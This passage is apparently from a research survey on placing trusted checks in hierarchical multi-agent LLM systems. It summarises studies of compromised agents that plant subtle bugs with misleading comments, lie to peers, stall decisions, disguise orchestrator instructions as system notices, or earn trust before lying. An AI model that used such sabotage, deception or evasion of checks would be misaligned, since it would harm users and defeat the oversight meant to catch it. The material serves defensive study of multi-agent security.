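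Groups of agents outside these experiments have behaved similarly. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a system that automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent proofs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that picked up exploits from a message board. It cautions that the agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how strongly the exploits spread.

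All this makes a compromised worker at the bottom of the hierarchy more dangerous wherever workers can see one another's output. In a strict tree, it can reach its peers only through its manager, but a shared code repository or notes file gives it a direct route. Any agent that approves work also becomes more dangerous, because a manager that accepts one worker's shortcut, deliberately or carelessly, may teach it to every agent that reads the record.

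An agent can also ruin a result without spreading anything. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents schedule meetings for a professor and several teaching assistants. When the three assistants' agents were honest, the group meeting was booked in 7 of 10 runs with every agent using GPT-5.4, and in all 10 with the professor's agent using Claude Opus 4.8. After the researchers replaced one of these assistants' agents with one that kept making excuses, the figures fell to 2 and 4. The professor's agent either cancelled a booking or waited for a decision that never came, although no agent had changed its mind about when to meet.

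The stalling agent would have a small influence weight in an averaging model, but it had almost a veto because nobody had said how many people were needed for the meeting to go ahead. A worker in a hierarchy has the same power if its manager won't report until every part is finished.

Rank made little difference to another attack by Chugh and colleagues, in which one agent falsely told another that an appointment had been cancelled. In the GPT-5.4 runs, the attack worked every time, whether the professor's agent or the student's agent told the lie. With Claude Opus 4.8 in one of the roles, it worked in 30% of runs when the professor's agent lied and 20% when the student's did. Agents sometimes acted on the claim even after noting that they had not verified it.

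### Hidden orchestrators and the effect of a role

The formulas let an agent's influence depend on its position, but they assume the position doesn't change how the agent behaves. Fukui (2026) tested that assumption in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*. In 365 runs, five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked with a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator or no leader. The hidden orchestrator edited and redistributed messages, which the workers saw as automatic policy updates. Half the conditions added lengthy ethical instructions.

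In one task, the agents discussed how to respond to a housing system that made increasingly abusive demands. Fukui scored each group on a "dissociation index", which rises with the share of private monologue and the number of protective words, and falls with the number of sexual words. With the ethical instructions in place, groups with a hidden orchestrator scored about one standard deviation higher than groups with an open leader. In those runs, about 44% of the hidden orchestrator's actions were private monologue, compared with 11% for its workers and 22% for an open leader. Hidden orchestrators said less in public than their workers, while open leaders said more than theirs.

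The index only counts words and actions, although its name suggests a disturbed mind. The orchestrator may have stayed silent simply because it had little reason to speak publicly. According to its instructions, members didn't know it existed and couldn't directly see its statements.

The other task was to review a software specification with three planted faults. Groups scored 100% for noticing at least one fault under every arrangement, so any change in the agents' private monologue had no visible effect on their work. That score is nearly meaningless by itself, because Fukui detected "noticing" by searching for keywords, and all 60 reviews of a specification with no planted faults also contained at least one of the keywords. Reviews of the faulty version contained many more words about the two technical faults, so the agents probably did find them, but the task was too easy to show whether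 a hidden orchestrator makes a group worse at it.

The preregistration is also weaker than the term implies, because Fukui registered the study after collecting the data for the first task and while collecting the data for the second, though before analysing either. The plan did not include the comparison between orchestrators and their workers. All the data came from a single model, apart from a small pilot with Llama 3.3 70B.

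The study therefore gives little reason to change the ranking of positions. It shows that a role can change how much an agent says and to whom, which could alter its influence, but it doesn't show any resulting damage. Its most relevant finding for the top of a hierarchy is a side result from a keyword search of the workers' public and private messages, which found no sign that any worker suspected a hidden orchestrator. An attacker who compromised an orchestrator like this one could present their own instructions as system notices, and the workers would have no particular agent to distrust.

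## Where theory says to put trusted checks

A trusted check is an agent, test or person, assumed to be reliable, that verifies or corrects what passes a given point in the hierarchy. In the simplest model, a perfect check has the opposite effect of a compromise. It keeps the checked agent's opinion at 0, the right answer, whatever the agent receives from others. The agent's neighbours read that opinion as usual, and any attack on the checked position fails.

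### Checks on the 13-agent tree

Take the 13-agent tree again, with communication in both directions and a truth weight λ of 0.2. The total error is the sum of the honest agents' opinions. The worst case is the position where one compromised agent does the most damage, and the average case assumes that the attack is equally likely to hit any of the 13 positions. The same equations as before, with each checked agent fixed at 0, give these results:

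| Checked positions | Total error, worst case | Total error, average case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | 2.00 |
| One worker | 3.40 | 1.66 |
| One manager | 3.09 | 1.16 |
| Orchestrator | 2.40 | 1.08 |
| Orchestrator and one manager | 2.40 | 0.72 |
| Orchestrator and two managers | 2.40 | 0.36 |
| Orchestrator and three managers | 0 | 0 |
| Two managers | 2.67 | 0.52 |
| Three managers | 0 | 0 |

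The best place for a single check is the orchestrator. With that check in place, the worst case is a compromised manager, which still moves each of its three workers to 0.8. Adding checks to one or two managers leaves the worst case at 2.40, because the attacker can compromise a manager without one. Adding checks to all three reduces it to zero. In the average case, every added check helps.

Checking the three managers but not the orchestrator also brings the error to zero. A defender who adds checks one at a time, starting with the best single position, therefore needs four checks when three would have been enough.

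However, these totals leave out the compromised agent's own opinion, so a compromised orchestrator still issues a wrong answer even when all three managers have checks. A defender who cares mainly about the final result has to check the orchestrator's output, since checks on the managers mostly protect the work done below them. A perfect check at the top would be hard to build, because it would require knowing the right answer to the whole task.

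### Trusted agents that are linked together

That calculation assumes the checks already have the answer. *Resilient Dynamic Average Consensus based on Trusted agents* (Bhattacharyya and Kalaimani, 2023) assumes less. Its trusted agents are immune to attack but have only their own measurements, and the goal is for all honest agents to follow the average of those measurements, which may change over time.

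Trusted agents accept values only from one another. An ordinary agent finds the lowest and highest values among its own and those of its trusted neighbours, ignores any neighbour whose value is outside that range, and averages the rest. Every honest agent then adds the latest change in its own measurement. A compromised agent can still influence an ordinary agent, but only within the range set by that agent's own value and those of its trusted neighbours.

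Bhattacharyya and Kalaimani prove that this works against any number of adversaries if the trusted agents form a connected dominating set. That means the trusted agents are linked to one another, directly or through other trusted agents, and every other agent has at least one trusted neighbour. In a star, the hub alone is enough. In a tree, the smallest such set is every agent with subordinates, so the 13-agent tree needs four trusted agents (the orchestrator and the three managers). If each superior had ten subordinates instead of three, a three-level tree would need 11 trusted agents out of 111.

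The three managers alone would be directly linked to every other agent, but not to one another. The missing links didn't matter when each manager already knew the right answer. Here the managers have to agree on an answer, and they can't do that without a trusted orchestrator.

The guarantee has two weaknesses for a hierarchy of AI agents. Trusted agents never listen to ordinary ones, so if the managers are trusted and the workers are not, nothing the workers find can reach the orchestrator, which defeats the purpose of delegating. The error bound is also very loose when measurements keep changing. For a tree of this size, it is more than 10⁴⁰ times the largest difference between two honest agents' changes in one round. The theorem is therefore informative mainly when the measurements stay constant or all change by the same amount.

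### Ignoring extreme neighbours

A defender without trusted agents can have each agent ignore outlying opinions. If an agent may have up to F compromised neighbours, then in each round it discards the F highest opinions above its own and the F lowest below its own. If there are fewer than F on either side, it discards all of those on that side. It then averages what is left. According to *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012), this brings the honest agents to agreement if the network is (2F + 1)-robust, which means 3-robust when F is 1.

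*On Connectivity and Robustness in Random Intersection Graphs* (Zhao, Yağan and Gligor, 2019) defines a network as k-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has a member with k or more neighbours outside that group. The idea is that two groups with different opinions can't both ignore all outside opinions, because some agent hears from too many outsiders to discard them all.

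A network can have many links and still fail to reach agreement. Suppose two tightly knit groups disagree, and each agent has exactly one neighbour in the other group. With F at 1, every agent discards that neighbour's value as an outlier, so the groups never agree, however large they are.

*Transitional Behavior of q-Composite Random Key Graphs with Applications to Networked Control* (2017) notes that a k-robust network is always k-connected, which means that it stays connected after losing any k − 1 agents. Removing one manager from a tree cuts off that manager's workers, so a tree is only 1-robust.

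The 3-robustness condition is sufficient but not necessary, so missing it doesn't prove that the method fails. But the method does fail in a tree, where a worker's only neighbour is its manager. If the manager's opinion differs from the worker's, it is automatically the most extreme one the worker hears, so the worker discards it. This protects the worker from a lying manager, but it also makes the worker ignore an honest one. The method makes much more sense for the orchestrator, which has three managers to compare.

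Extra links would help. In a 3-robust network every agent has at least three neighbours, so each worker needs at least two more. That takes at least nine new links on top of the tree's 12. Linking workers to one another takes the fewest new links, but it also gives a compromised worker a direct route to its peers.

In *Leveraging Diversity for Achieving Resilient Consensus in Sparse Networks*, Ghawash and Abbas (2019) suggest using several types of agent with different weaknesses, so that one attack can compromise only one type. In one of their examples, using three types made a network as robust as adding six links did. But this approach improves only networks that are already fairly robust, which excludes trees.

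### Rounding opinions off

Amir and colleagues' coarse-grained averaging rule needs no trusted agents or extra links. Each agent rounds its neighbours' opinions to the nearest multiple of 1/m, averages them, and rounds the result in the same way. If a value is exactly halfway between two multiples, the agent picks the one closer to its previous opinion. The rounding often removes small influences from a distant lying agent.

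In the 13-agent tree, if the honest agents start at 0, have no outside evidence and use plain averaging, a compromised agent in any position moves them all to 1. If they round to the nearest tenth, a compromised worker moves its manager and its two fellow workers to 0.5 and the orchestrator to 0.2, while the other branches stay at 0. A compromised orchestrator still moves all the honest agents to 0.8. If the agents round to 0 or 1, which amounts to a majority vote among neighbours, a compromised orchestrator or worker changes no honest agent's opinion, and a compromised manager changes only the opinions of its three workers.

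Coarse rounding blocks correct information as well as false information. If one worker has the right answer and all the others start wrong, that answer has no effect in the majority version. Amir and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, in which a finer grid makes the group's final opinion more accurate but lets a liar's influence spread further.

They prove that agents beyond a certain distance from any liar will probably end up close to the truth if the starting errors are independent and average zero, and if the number of agents within a given distance doesn't grow too fast as that distance increases. A branching tree fails the last condition. When every superior has three subordinates, for example, the number roughly triples with each level. A tree of 13 agents is also so small that hardly any agent is far from a liar.

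### Placing checks on a budget

Control theorists have long studied leader selection, the problem of choosing a fixed number of agents to hold at a reference value so that the rest of the network follows it closely. Itkin (2026), in *How Much Does Correctness Cost?*, adds prices and gives the defender a total budget. A check, or "oracle", at agent *i* costs cᵢ and pulls that agent towards the truth with strength wᵢ, and stronger checks cost more.

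The network enters through a matrix:

M = L + κI + W

The matrix L describes the links between agents, with each agent's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 wherever two agents are linked. The number κ is the strength of a weak pull towards the truth on every agent, and W has the strengths of the checks on its diagonal. If g lists the pushes from faulty agents, the group settles with errors M⁻¹g.

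Itkin's objective is to make the "coherence" H, the sum of the diagonal entries of M⁻¹, as small as possible. Each entry is the distance an agent's settled opinion moves when a push of size one acts on that agent, so a low H describes a group that is hard to disturb. (Despite the name, lower coherence is better.)

The greedy rule buys checks one at a time. At each step it chooses the agent with the highest

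gain per dollar = (1/cᵢ) × wᵢ Rᵢ / (1 + wᵢ Dᵢ)

Here Dᵢ is agent *i*'s diagonal entry in M⁻¹, and Rᵢ is the sum of the squares of all the entries in its column. The column lists how far a push on agent *i* moves every agent, so Rᵢ is large for agents whose errors spread widely. Itkin calls the whole score "resolvent centrality per dollar". It measures how much an agent matters to the rest of the group, adjusted for the strength that the money buys there. The scores change after each purchase because a check makes other checks nearby less valuable.

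The same diminishing returns apply to an attacker who adds compromised agents one at a time, and Itkin proves that they also apply to checks of different strengths. A standard theorem then guarantees that choosing checks greedily achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest reduction possible within the budget. To get the full guarantee when costs differ, the defender must also try every starting set of up to three checks and continue greedily from each. The 13-agent tree has 377 such sets, which a computer can easily try.

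The guarantee covers only H. Itkin's *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a companion paper, gives a six-agent example in which one pair of checks is better on H but another is better on expected squared error. Itkin also notes that the proof fails for a worst-case objective. The worst-case column for the tree shows the same kind of difficulty. Once the orchestrator has a check, the first two manager checks don't reduce the error, and the third removes all that remains. A rule that evaluates only the next check therefore misses the benefit of adding all three.

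H also gives no special weight to the agent that issues the result, so a defender who cares mostly about the final answer would need a different objective. With κ at 0.3 and a check strength of 12 (values from an example in the companion paper), the first check on the 13-agent tree reduces H by 1.84 at a manager, 1.59 at a worker and 1.50 at the orchestrator. With κ at 0.1, the reduction is largest at the orchestrator (6.64, compared with 6.42 at a manager and 4.91 at a worker). The ranking of a compromised orchestrator and a compromised manager also reversed as the truth weight changed.

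Itkin also compares using a few strong checks with using many medium ones. In a fully connected group, spreading the budget evenly is best if each addition to a check's budget adds less strength than the last. Putting it all into one check is best only if strength rises steeply enough with budget. Itkin tested Qwen3 language models on choosing which of two answers the evidence supported. On factual questions, the average probability they gave to the right answer rose from 0.86 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.94 for one with 1.7 billion, and hardly rose after that, which favours many medium checks. On predicting a program's output, only the larger models did better than guessing. Itkin treats these probabilities as a stand-in for the strength of a check and acknowledges that this link is largely untested.

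### Tests of placement

In simulations, careful placement is often only modestly better than random placement. In the companion paper's example of 15 agents in three tight clusters, H is 9.1 without checks. Placing eight checks by the greedy rule cuts H to 2.3, and placing them at random cuts it to 2.5. Placing them on the agents with the most links does worst, at 2.9, presumably because it ignores overlap between neighbouring checks.

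Itkin found a larger effect in a group of 25 language-model agents on a network with a few large hubs. Six agents always gave the false answer, and the ordinary agents voted on a question with no content, so they could only follow their neighbours. For the true answer to win half the time, the group needed about two correctors in the best-connected positions, or about seven in random positions. This supports checking hubs, though it doesn't test the greedy rule. When Itkin gave the ordinary agents evidence about a real question, the advantage of using the best-connected positions shrank from 75 percentage points to zero, because agents that can see the answer don't need a well-placed neighbour.

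*BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar greedy method to decide which outputs an auditing agent should inspect. It scores each output by multiplying the number of rounds since the last audit of the agent that wrote it by the number of outputs that depend on it, counting the output itself. The method then places audits where they stop the most unchecked material from being passed on.

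Auditing outputs at random gave most of the benefit of choosing them with the greedy method. With a fifth of the agents compromised, accuracy on a set of reasoning problems was 39% without audits. Auditing 40% of the outputs at random raised it to 82%, and choosing them with the greedy method raised it to 86%. On an open-ended research task, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.82 with random audits and to 0.90 with the greedy method.

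### Checks that are wrong, late or compromised

Real checks make mistakes. In tests by Wang and colleagues, auditing every output raised false alarms on 12% to 16% of tasks where nothing was wrong, compared with about 5% when they audited 40% of outputs and none when they audited 20%.

A wrong check at the top of a hierarchy is particularly harmful because it does the same damage as a compromised orchestrator. Suppose a check on the tree's orchestrator is wrong 10% of the time, and holds the orchestrator at 1 when it is wrong. Without an attack, this adds an average of 0.49 per task to the total error, which includes the orchestrator's own error. The check's benefit in the average case makes up for this added error only if attacks hit at least half of all tasks. If the check is wrong 1% of the time, attacks need to hit only about 5% of tasks. The comparison is unfavorable to checks because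 it assumes that the tree makes no mistakes unless it is attacked.

In Itkin's model, agents copy the majority of their neighbours, and a check that is right with probability *q* counts for 2*q* − 1 of a perfect one. A check that is right 90% of the time therefore counts for 0.8, and one that is right half the time counts for nothing. Putting a mediocre check on a dominant hub is risky because the whole group follows it when it is wrong. Several decent checks that share the influence are safer, at least if their errors are independent.

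Itkin shows that a biased check should have only limited influence on other agents, because beyond a certain point it spreads more of its own bias than it removes from them.

Late checks can be worse than weak ones. The companion paper studies corrections that respond to old opinions. Suppose a group's estimate is too high by 1, and each round's correction removes 80% of the error from two rounds earlier. The error goes to 0.2, −0.6, −1.4 and −1.56, then swings back even further, because the corrections keep pushing after the estimate has passed the truth. When neighbours do little to steady one another, preventing these growing swings requires a correction below 100% of the observed error with a delay of one round, about 62% with two and about 45% with three.

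The evidence from language models is more limited. In number-estimating debates where a program calculated the corrections, errors varied more when delays were longer in five of six models. A study with 400 factual questions could not establish whether delay made errors vary more or less.

Attackers can also compromise a check. Ghawash and Abbas call it "highly optimistic" to assume that trusted agents always work properly. In the scheme of Bhattacharyya and Kalaimani, a worker whose only trusted neighbour is its manager has no defence if that manager is compromised. Using a different model or a different kind of test for each check makes one attack less likely to defeat them all, but this doesn't help when everything passes through a single check.

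### Attackers who respond to the checks

An attacker who can see where the checks are will go elsewhere. On the tree, a check at the orchestrator reduces the average error to 1.08, but an attacker who knows about it can compromise a manager instead and cause an error of 2.40. The defender can hide the check and move it at random between tasks. The best random placement puts it at the orchestrator about 19% of the time and at each manager about 27% of the time, which lowers the worst expected error only slightly, from 2.40 to about 2.12. It also leaves the orchestrator's answer unchecked on most tasks, so this approach makes more sense for extra checks than for the check that protects the final result.

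*Adversarial Coordination on Social Networks* (Hajaj, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment on trusted members in which 556 people took turns playing 1,080 one-minute games on networks. In each game, 20 players tried to agree on red or green while seeing only their neighbours' choices, and up to five hidden adversaries tried to stop them. In some games, one, two or five of the 20 carried a mark that showed their neighbours they were not adversaries.

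Overall, the marked players had an almost undetectable effect on how often groups agreed. The exception was games with five adversaries in which neighbours could also send messages. In those games, groups with at least two marked players did significantly better than groups with none. Messages alone helped far more, and with five adversaries, groups that could send them were 54.5% more likely to agree.

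This result is weaker evidence against trusted checks than it seems, because neither colour was correct and the marked players knew no more than anyone else. The experiment tested whether it helps to know who is honest, not whether it helps to have someone who can find the right answer. Ordinary players also made little use of the information. When choosing their first colour, they followed marked neighbours somewhat less than unmarked ones, while adversaries reacted more strongly against marked neighbours.

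The marked players' positions were random, so Hajaj and colleagues tested better positions using simulated players modelled on the real ones. Placing marked players where they had the most distinct neighbours clearly helped against randomly placed adversaries. But when two adversaries then chose their positions the same way, groups seldom agreed, even though the marked players had taken the best positions first. Two well-placed marked players also did better than five. Hajaj and colleagues suspect that the five were often not linked to one another and settled on different colours, each influencing its many neighbours to choose a different colour. A connected dominating set would prevent that, because its members are all linked.

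## What checks at different positions have achieved in practice

On the 13-agent tree, a single check helps most at the orchestrator, and checks on the managers mainly protect the work below them. Researchers have tried real checks at the end of the work, at selected steps, on the links between agents, and after an attack has spread. Most of these experiments tested a check in only one location, so they are better evidence of how well it works there than of whether it would work better elsewhere.

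### A reviewer and a fixer at the end

*Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues, 2026) adds a check at the end of a chain of AI agents that write software. A product manager, an architect and a project manager plan the program, an engineer writes it, and a reviewer reports on it. Each agent acts once and reads everything written before its turn. In the unprotected chain, no agent acts on the reviewer's report, so the engineer's code is final. In the protected chain, the reviewer either approves the code or lists its faults, and if it lists any, an extra agent called the fixer rewrites the code.

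The researchers compromised the engineer by telling it to plant subtle bugs, such as a loop that stops one step early, and to write comments that would mislead the reviewer. They used 164 short Python problems from the HumanEval benchmark and counted how many final programs passed the tests. All the agents in a run used the same model.

| Model | Honest engineer, no fixer | Compromised engineer, no fixer | Honest engineer, with fixer | Compromised engineer, with fixer |
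|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 84.1% | 81.7% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.5% | 70.7% | 92.7% | 92.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 97.6% | 43.9% | 97.6% | 97.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.1% | 56.7% | 83.5% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.1% | 60.4% | 83.5% | 81.1% |

With the largest Qwen model, the compromised engineer lowered the chain's score by 53.7 percentage points without the fixer and by 0.6 points, or one problem, with it. Under a second style of instructions, the fixer reduced the loss from 39.0 points to zero. The fixer also did little harm when the engineer was not compromised.

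Bigger models were generally better at sabotage, because planting a bug that looks like an honest mistake takes skill. The smallest Qwen model solved 23.2% of the problems whether or not its engineer agent was compromised. But bigger models were also better at finding and repairing the bugs.

In the four models with at least 9 billion parameters, the attack broke 212 solutions without the fixer and 19 with it. In seven of those 19 cases, the reviewer approved the bad code. It once reported a passing result for an input on which the code fails, which running the code would have exposed. In 11 cases, the reviewer reported a fault but the fixer's version still failed. The surrounding software caused the remaining case, which was the largest Qwen model's only failure. The reviewer had found the bug, but its report happened to include the phrase that signals approval, so the software skipped the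 fixer.

A check here corresponds to a check on the orchestrator's output. In theory, such a check is difficult because the checker has to know the right answer to the whole task. That was fairly easy in this experiment, because the problems were short and the reviewer had the full problem statement and three honest plans. The reviewer also had instructions to look for faults, whereas the senior agents that Xie and colleagues tested almost always agreed with the manager below them.

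McAllister and colleagues compromised only the engineer. A compromised architect could corrupt the plans that the reviewer and fixer rely on, and a compromised fixer's changes would be final. The attacker in their experiment followed fixed instructions and didn't adapt to the reviewer. They also note that subtle bugs in a large codebase are probably harder to catch in one pass, and that nobody knows whether repair will keep up with sabotage in models much larger than 27 billion parameters.

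### Checks at the most damaging steps

Checking every step of a long workflow can be expensive. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that a single check could multiply the cost of a step by up to 53. Their checks use language models, for example by asking a stronger model to criticise an answer or by taking the most common of several answers. Their system, also called Sherlock, chooses which steps to check within a budget.

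To measure the impact of an error, the researchers ran a workflow normally, then damaged one step and reran everything after it:

impact of step *n* = average loss of final accuracy when step *n* is faulty

The researchers damaged a step by changing its instructions, removing information it had received from earlier steps, or replacing its output with a faulty one. These made up about 29%, 19% and 53% of the faults, respectively, to match how often similar failures occurred in an earlier study of multi-agent systems. The researchers turned off the models' random variation so that it wouldn't affect the comparison. They collected more than 15,000 runs of over 100 workflows.

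Faults in the final step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first step. Faults in intermediate steps did less because later steps could often correct them. They did more damage in intermediate steps that combined more inputs, but the number of later steps that read a step's output made little or no difference. Sherlock therefore checks the final step, then the first step, then the steps with the most inputs, until it reaches its budget.

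If the 13-agent tree passes instructions down once and reports up once, its work has 17 steps, with two each for the orchestrator and the three managers and one for each of the nine workers. With five checks, this rule would cover the orchestrator's final answer, its opening instructions and the three managers' summaries. This is close to checking the orchestrator and the managers, the four trusted agents in Bhattacharyya and Kalaimani's theorem, but the managers' instructions to their workers would go unchecked.

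Two differences explain why the finding about readers seems to conflict with Vial and Subramanian's model, in which the best targets have many readers and few sources. Ro and colleagues count only errors in the final output, so a step that passes an error to five others does no damage if the error disappears before the end. Vial and Subramanian's attacker also works by adding false sources, which have less effect on a step with many inputs, whereas in Ro and colleagues' study the step itself fails.

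The final step ranks first partly because of the method, since replacing the final output with a faulty one is bound to spoil the result. But in the four-agent chain of *Train Locally, Learn Together*, compromising the last agent had little effect. The faults behind this ranking were also meant to resemble accidents, whereas an attacker would choose the kind of fault that later steps are least likely to correct.

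Sherlock raised accuracy by 18.3% on average compared with no checks. Its checks cost 26.0% less than those of AFlow, a method that searches for a good workflow by trial and error. These gains come partly from choosing a suitable kind of check for each step. To isolate the effect of placement, the researchers kept that choice the same and compared their order for placing checks with random and evenly spaced placement on an equal budget. Their order gave higher accuracy while using less of the budget.

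Sherlock starts the next steps while a check is still running. If the check changes the output too much, the system throws away the work that depended on it and restarts those steps from the corrected output. Overlapping checks with later steps cut the average time to a fully checked result by 22% to 49%, depending on the benchmark. Restarting from the corrected output should also avoid the growing swings that Itkin found with late corrections. But a system can't take back an email or a payment, so any step that acts on the outside world should still wait for the check to finish.

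### Finding a fault and stopping it

A defender may also want to know which agent caused a failure. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSoV*, adapt a method from manufacturing, where a flaw introduced at one station affects measurements further down the line. They divide a run into stages and describe it with two equations:

xₖ = F xₖ₋₁ + B uₖ + H zₖ + noise

yₖ = C xₖ + noise

Here xₖ is a list of numbers describing the state of the work after stage *k*, uₖ is the information supplied to that stage, and zₖ is any fault introduced there. An observer sees only yₖ, such as a numerical summary of an agent's reply. The tables F, B and H describe how the previous state, the supplied information and any fault affect the new state, and C describes how that state affects what the observer sees. A fault at stage *k* changes the observation *m* stages later by C Fᵐ H zₖ, so faults that start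 at different stages leave different patterns. The method looks for the source whose pattern best explains the deviations from a normal run.

If measuring every stage takes too many resources, the method picks a set of stages that best distinguishes between the possible patterns. A second measurement adds little if it would show the same pattern as the first.

The best place to find a fault may therefore be a poor place to stop it. A check meant to stop faults should be somewhere they all have to pass, such as the final answer, but by then the traces of different faults have merged. In the 13-agent tree with reports travelling up and a truth weight of 0.2, one compromised manager moves the orchestrator about as far as four compromised workers do. A check on the orchestrator's answer could stop either attack but could hardly distinguish them. A check on the managers' reports could distinguish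 them, because one report would be completely wrong in the first case and at least two would be partly wrong in the second.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on recorded runs of Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that search the web and write code. The method located faults as well when it measured only 10% of the stages as when it measured all of them. Even with every stage measured, it picked the right step in only 39.3% of failed runs, compared with 31.5% when GPT-5.5 read the whole record. Both percentages come from only 54 failed runs. On runs of a single agent calling software tools, the method needed to measure more of the stages.

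More monitoring could make the diagnosis less accurate. In a third set of runs, accuracy improved when the outputs of either of two particular agents were hidden. The stage where a failure began was not always the one whose input most influenced the final output. The method only analyses finished runs and blocks nothing, so its practical use is to show a defender where to make a repair or add a check.

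### Trust scores on the links

Abedini and colleagues place their defence on the links between agents. The system's owner asks the agents questions with known answers and scores each agent on the answer it gives before reading any other agent's. The score appears next to every message that agent sends. The agents receiving these messages are instructed to rank their neighbours by score and follow the most trusted answer, even if another answer has more votes.

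In the warm-up version, each agent answers ten practice questions. Its score is the square of the proportion it gets right, so 80% correct gives 0.64. The score does not change afterwards. In the random version, every agent starts at 0.5, and the owner updates the scores on a random 20% of the real questions. A third version combines the two. The table shows attack success rates, defined as in the position experiment.

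| Model | No defence | Random scoring | Warm-up only | Warm-up only, attacker earns trust first | Warm-up and random scoring, attacker earns trust first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |

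Warm-up scores cut the attack success rate for Qwen3-235B from 0.22 to 0.03 when the attacker lied from the start. But when the attacker answered the practice questions correctly and then began to lie, the rate rose to 0.61. The frozen scores led honest agents to trust the attacker, which made every model more vulnerable than with no defence. Random scoring after the warm-up brought the rate for Qwen3-235B down to 0.08, but three of the five models were still easier to mislead than with no defence. This was a worst case, since the attacker knew when the warm-up was taking place.

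These rates are averages over attacks from the hub, from a leaf and in a fully connected group, so they don't directly show where trust scores help most. But they suggest that the scores work against a compromised hub, although the formulas for the star rule this out. The hub attack was nearly always the most successful of the three, so its rate for Qwen3-235B without a defence was probably at least the average of 0.22. With warm-up scores the average was 0.03, so if the three positions count equally, the hub's rate can't have been much above 0.09. Unlike a leaf in the formulas, a language model can presumably respond to a low score by relying more on its own judgement, which lowers its peer pull ψ.

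The defence scores only an agent's first answer to each question. Even with random scoring, an attacker that always starts with the right answer and argues for a wrong one later in the discussion would apparently keep a high score. Scoring would also be harder in a hierarchy, where agents do different jobs and one set of practice questions may not suit them all.

### Filters at every agent

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) have each agent score its own answer and its neighbours' answers in every round. The agent discards up to F of the lowest-scoring neighbours' answers, but only those that score below its own, and then revises its answer using the rest. F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours the defender expects any agent to have.

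This suits a hierarchy better than discarding extreme opinions does, because a worker that disagrees with its manager can still keep the manager's answer if it judges that answer at least as good as its own.

The supporting theory still doesn't cover a tree. It requires an (F + 1)-robust network, and a tree isn't robust enough even when F is 1, because a worker that discards its manager has no other agent to hear from. The theory also guarantees only that any answer an agent keeps scores at least as high, in that agent's judgment, as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent, which doesn't ensure that the answer is true.

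In one test, four honest GPT-5.6-sol agents and three attackers discussed problems from the HMMT mathematics contest for six rounds. The honest agents had solved every problem before the discussion. Afterwards, they were right 93% of the time with the filter. They were right only 10% of the time with a rival method that relies on agents' self-reported confidence, because the attackers claimed to be certain.

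The filter prevented a takeover, but these honest agents would have done even better working alone. Weaker agents gained more from communicating. On another set of mathematics problems, a small Qwen model's accuracy rose from about 43% to between 55% and 60%, while the stronger models working with it improved slightly.

The attackers in these tests used a fairly simple strategy, replaying a weak model's answers and claiming full confidence in them. Lee and colleagues also warn that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and stay wrong. The filter needs two model calls per agent in each round, so a run with seven agents and six rounds takes 91 calls, including the initial answers.

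### Tracing an attack back to its source

The remaining approach doesn't need a fixed location. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets a group of agents talk for three rounds and then searches the record for contamination. A fast program first rates how suspicious each reply looks. Starting from the most suspicious replies, a small trained model follows the links between agents and rounds, deciding at each point whether to continue or stop. A language model then examines the replies collected along the way and labels the harmful ones. A harmful reply counts as a source if no other harmful reply leads into it. The system repairs the sources, for example by cleaning an agent's memory or fetching a tool's output again, and reruns whatever depended on them.

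In a tree of GPT-4o-mini agents attacked with misleading text on common-sense questions, the defence cut the share of compromised agents from 50.0% to 18.0%. When the attack came through a tool's output, the share fell from 48.3% to 8.0%. Results were similar for chains, stars and random networks, although the researchers had trained the searching model only on random networks. They also tried seven other defences. One of these, Huang and colleagues' Inspector, helped against tool attacks but made attacks on mathematics questions more successful.

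Repairing the source worked better than cutting off the harmful agents. On random networks under tool attacks, the group completed 96.7% of tasks safely after repair, compared with 86.7% when the system removed suspicious material. Removing an agent's output also removes any useful work in it. In a tree, cutting off a manager would also lose the work of its three workers.

The search method also affected how many agents remained compromised. With misleading text on random networks, 18.3% remained compromised when the trained model chose where to look, 31.0% when the system examined only the replies with the highest initial risk ratings, and 38.0% when it searched at random. The search was also less effective without a full record, with 33.7% remaining compromised when the system had only the agents' replies and not the messages, memories and tool outputs behind them.

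One problem with fixed checks is that an attacker can go where there are none. Tracing addresses this, but only after the damage has begun. If a worker has already deleted a file, rerunning the discussion won't bring it back.

### Comparisons at equal cost

| Method | Where it acts | Comparison of locations |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer and fixer (McAllister and colleagues) | End of the chain | None |
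| Selected checks (Ro and colleagues) | Final step, first step, then steps with many inputs | Against random and evenly spaced checks on the same budget |
| Selected measurements (Zhang and colleagues) | Stages that help identify the source | Different numbers of stages, for diagnosis only |
| Trust scores (Abedini and colleagues) | Links | Three attacker positions, averaged together |
| Filters (Lee and colleagues) | Every agent | Several networks, with the filter at every agent |
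| Tracing and repair (Yan and colleagues) | Source of the contamination | Different ways of searching, with the other parts unchanged |

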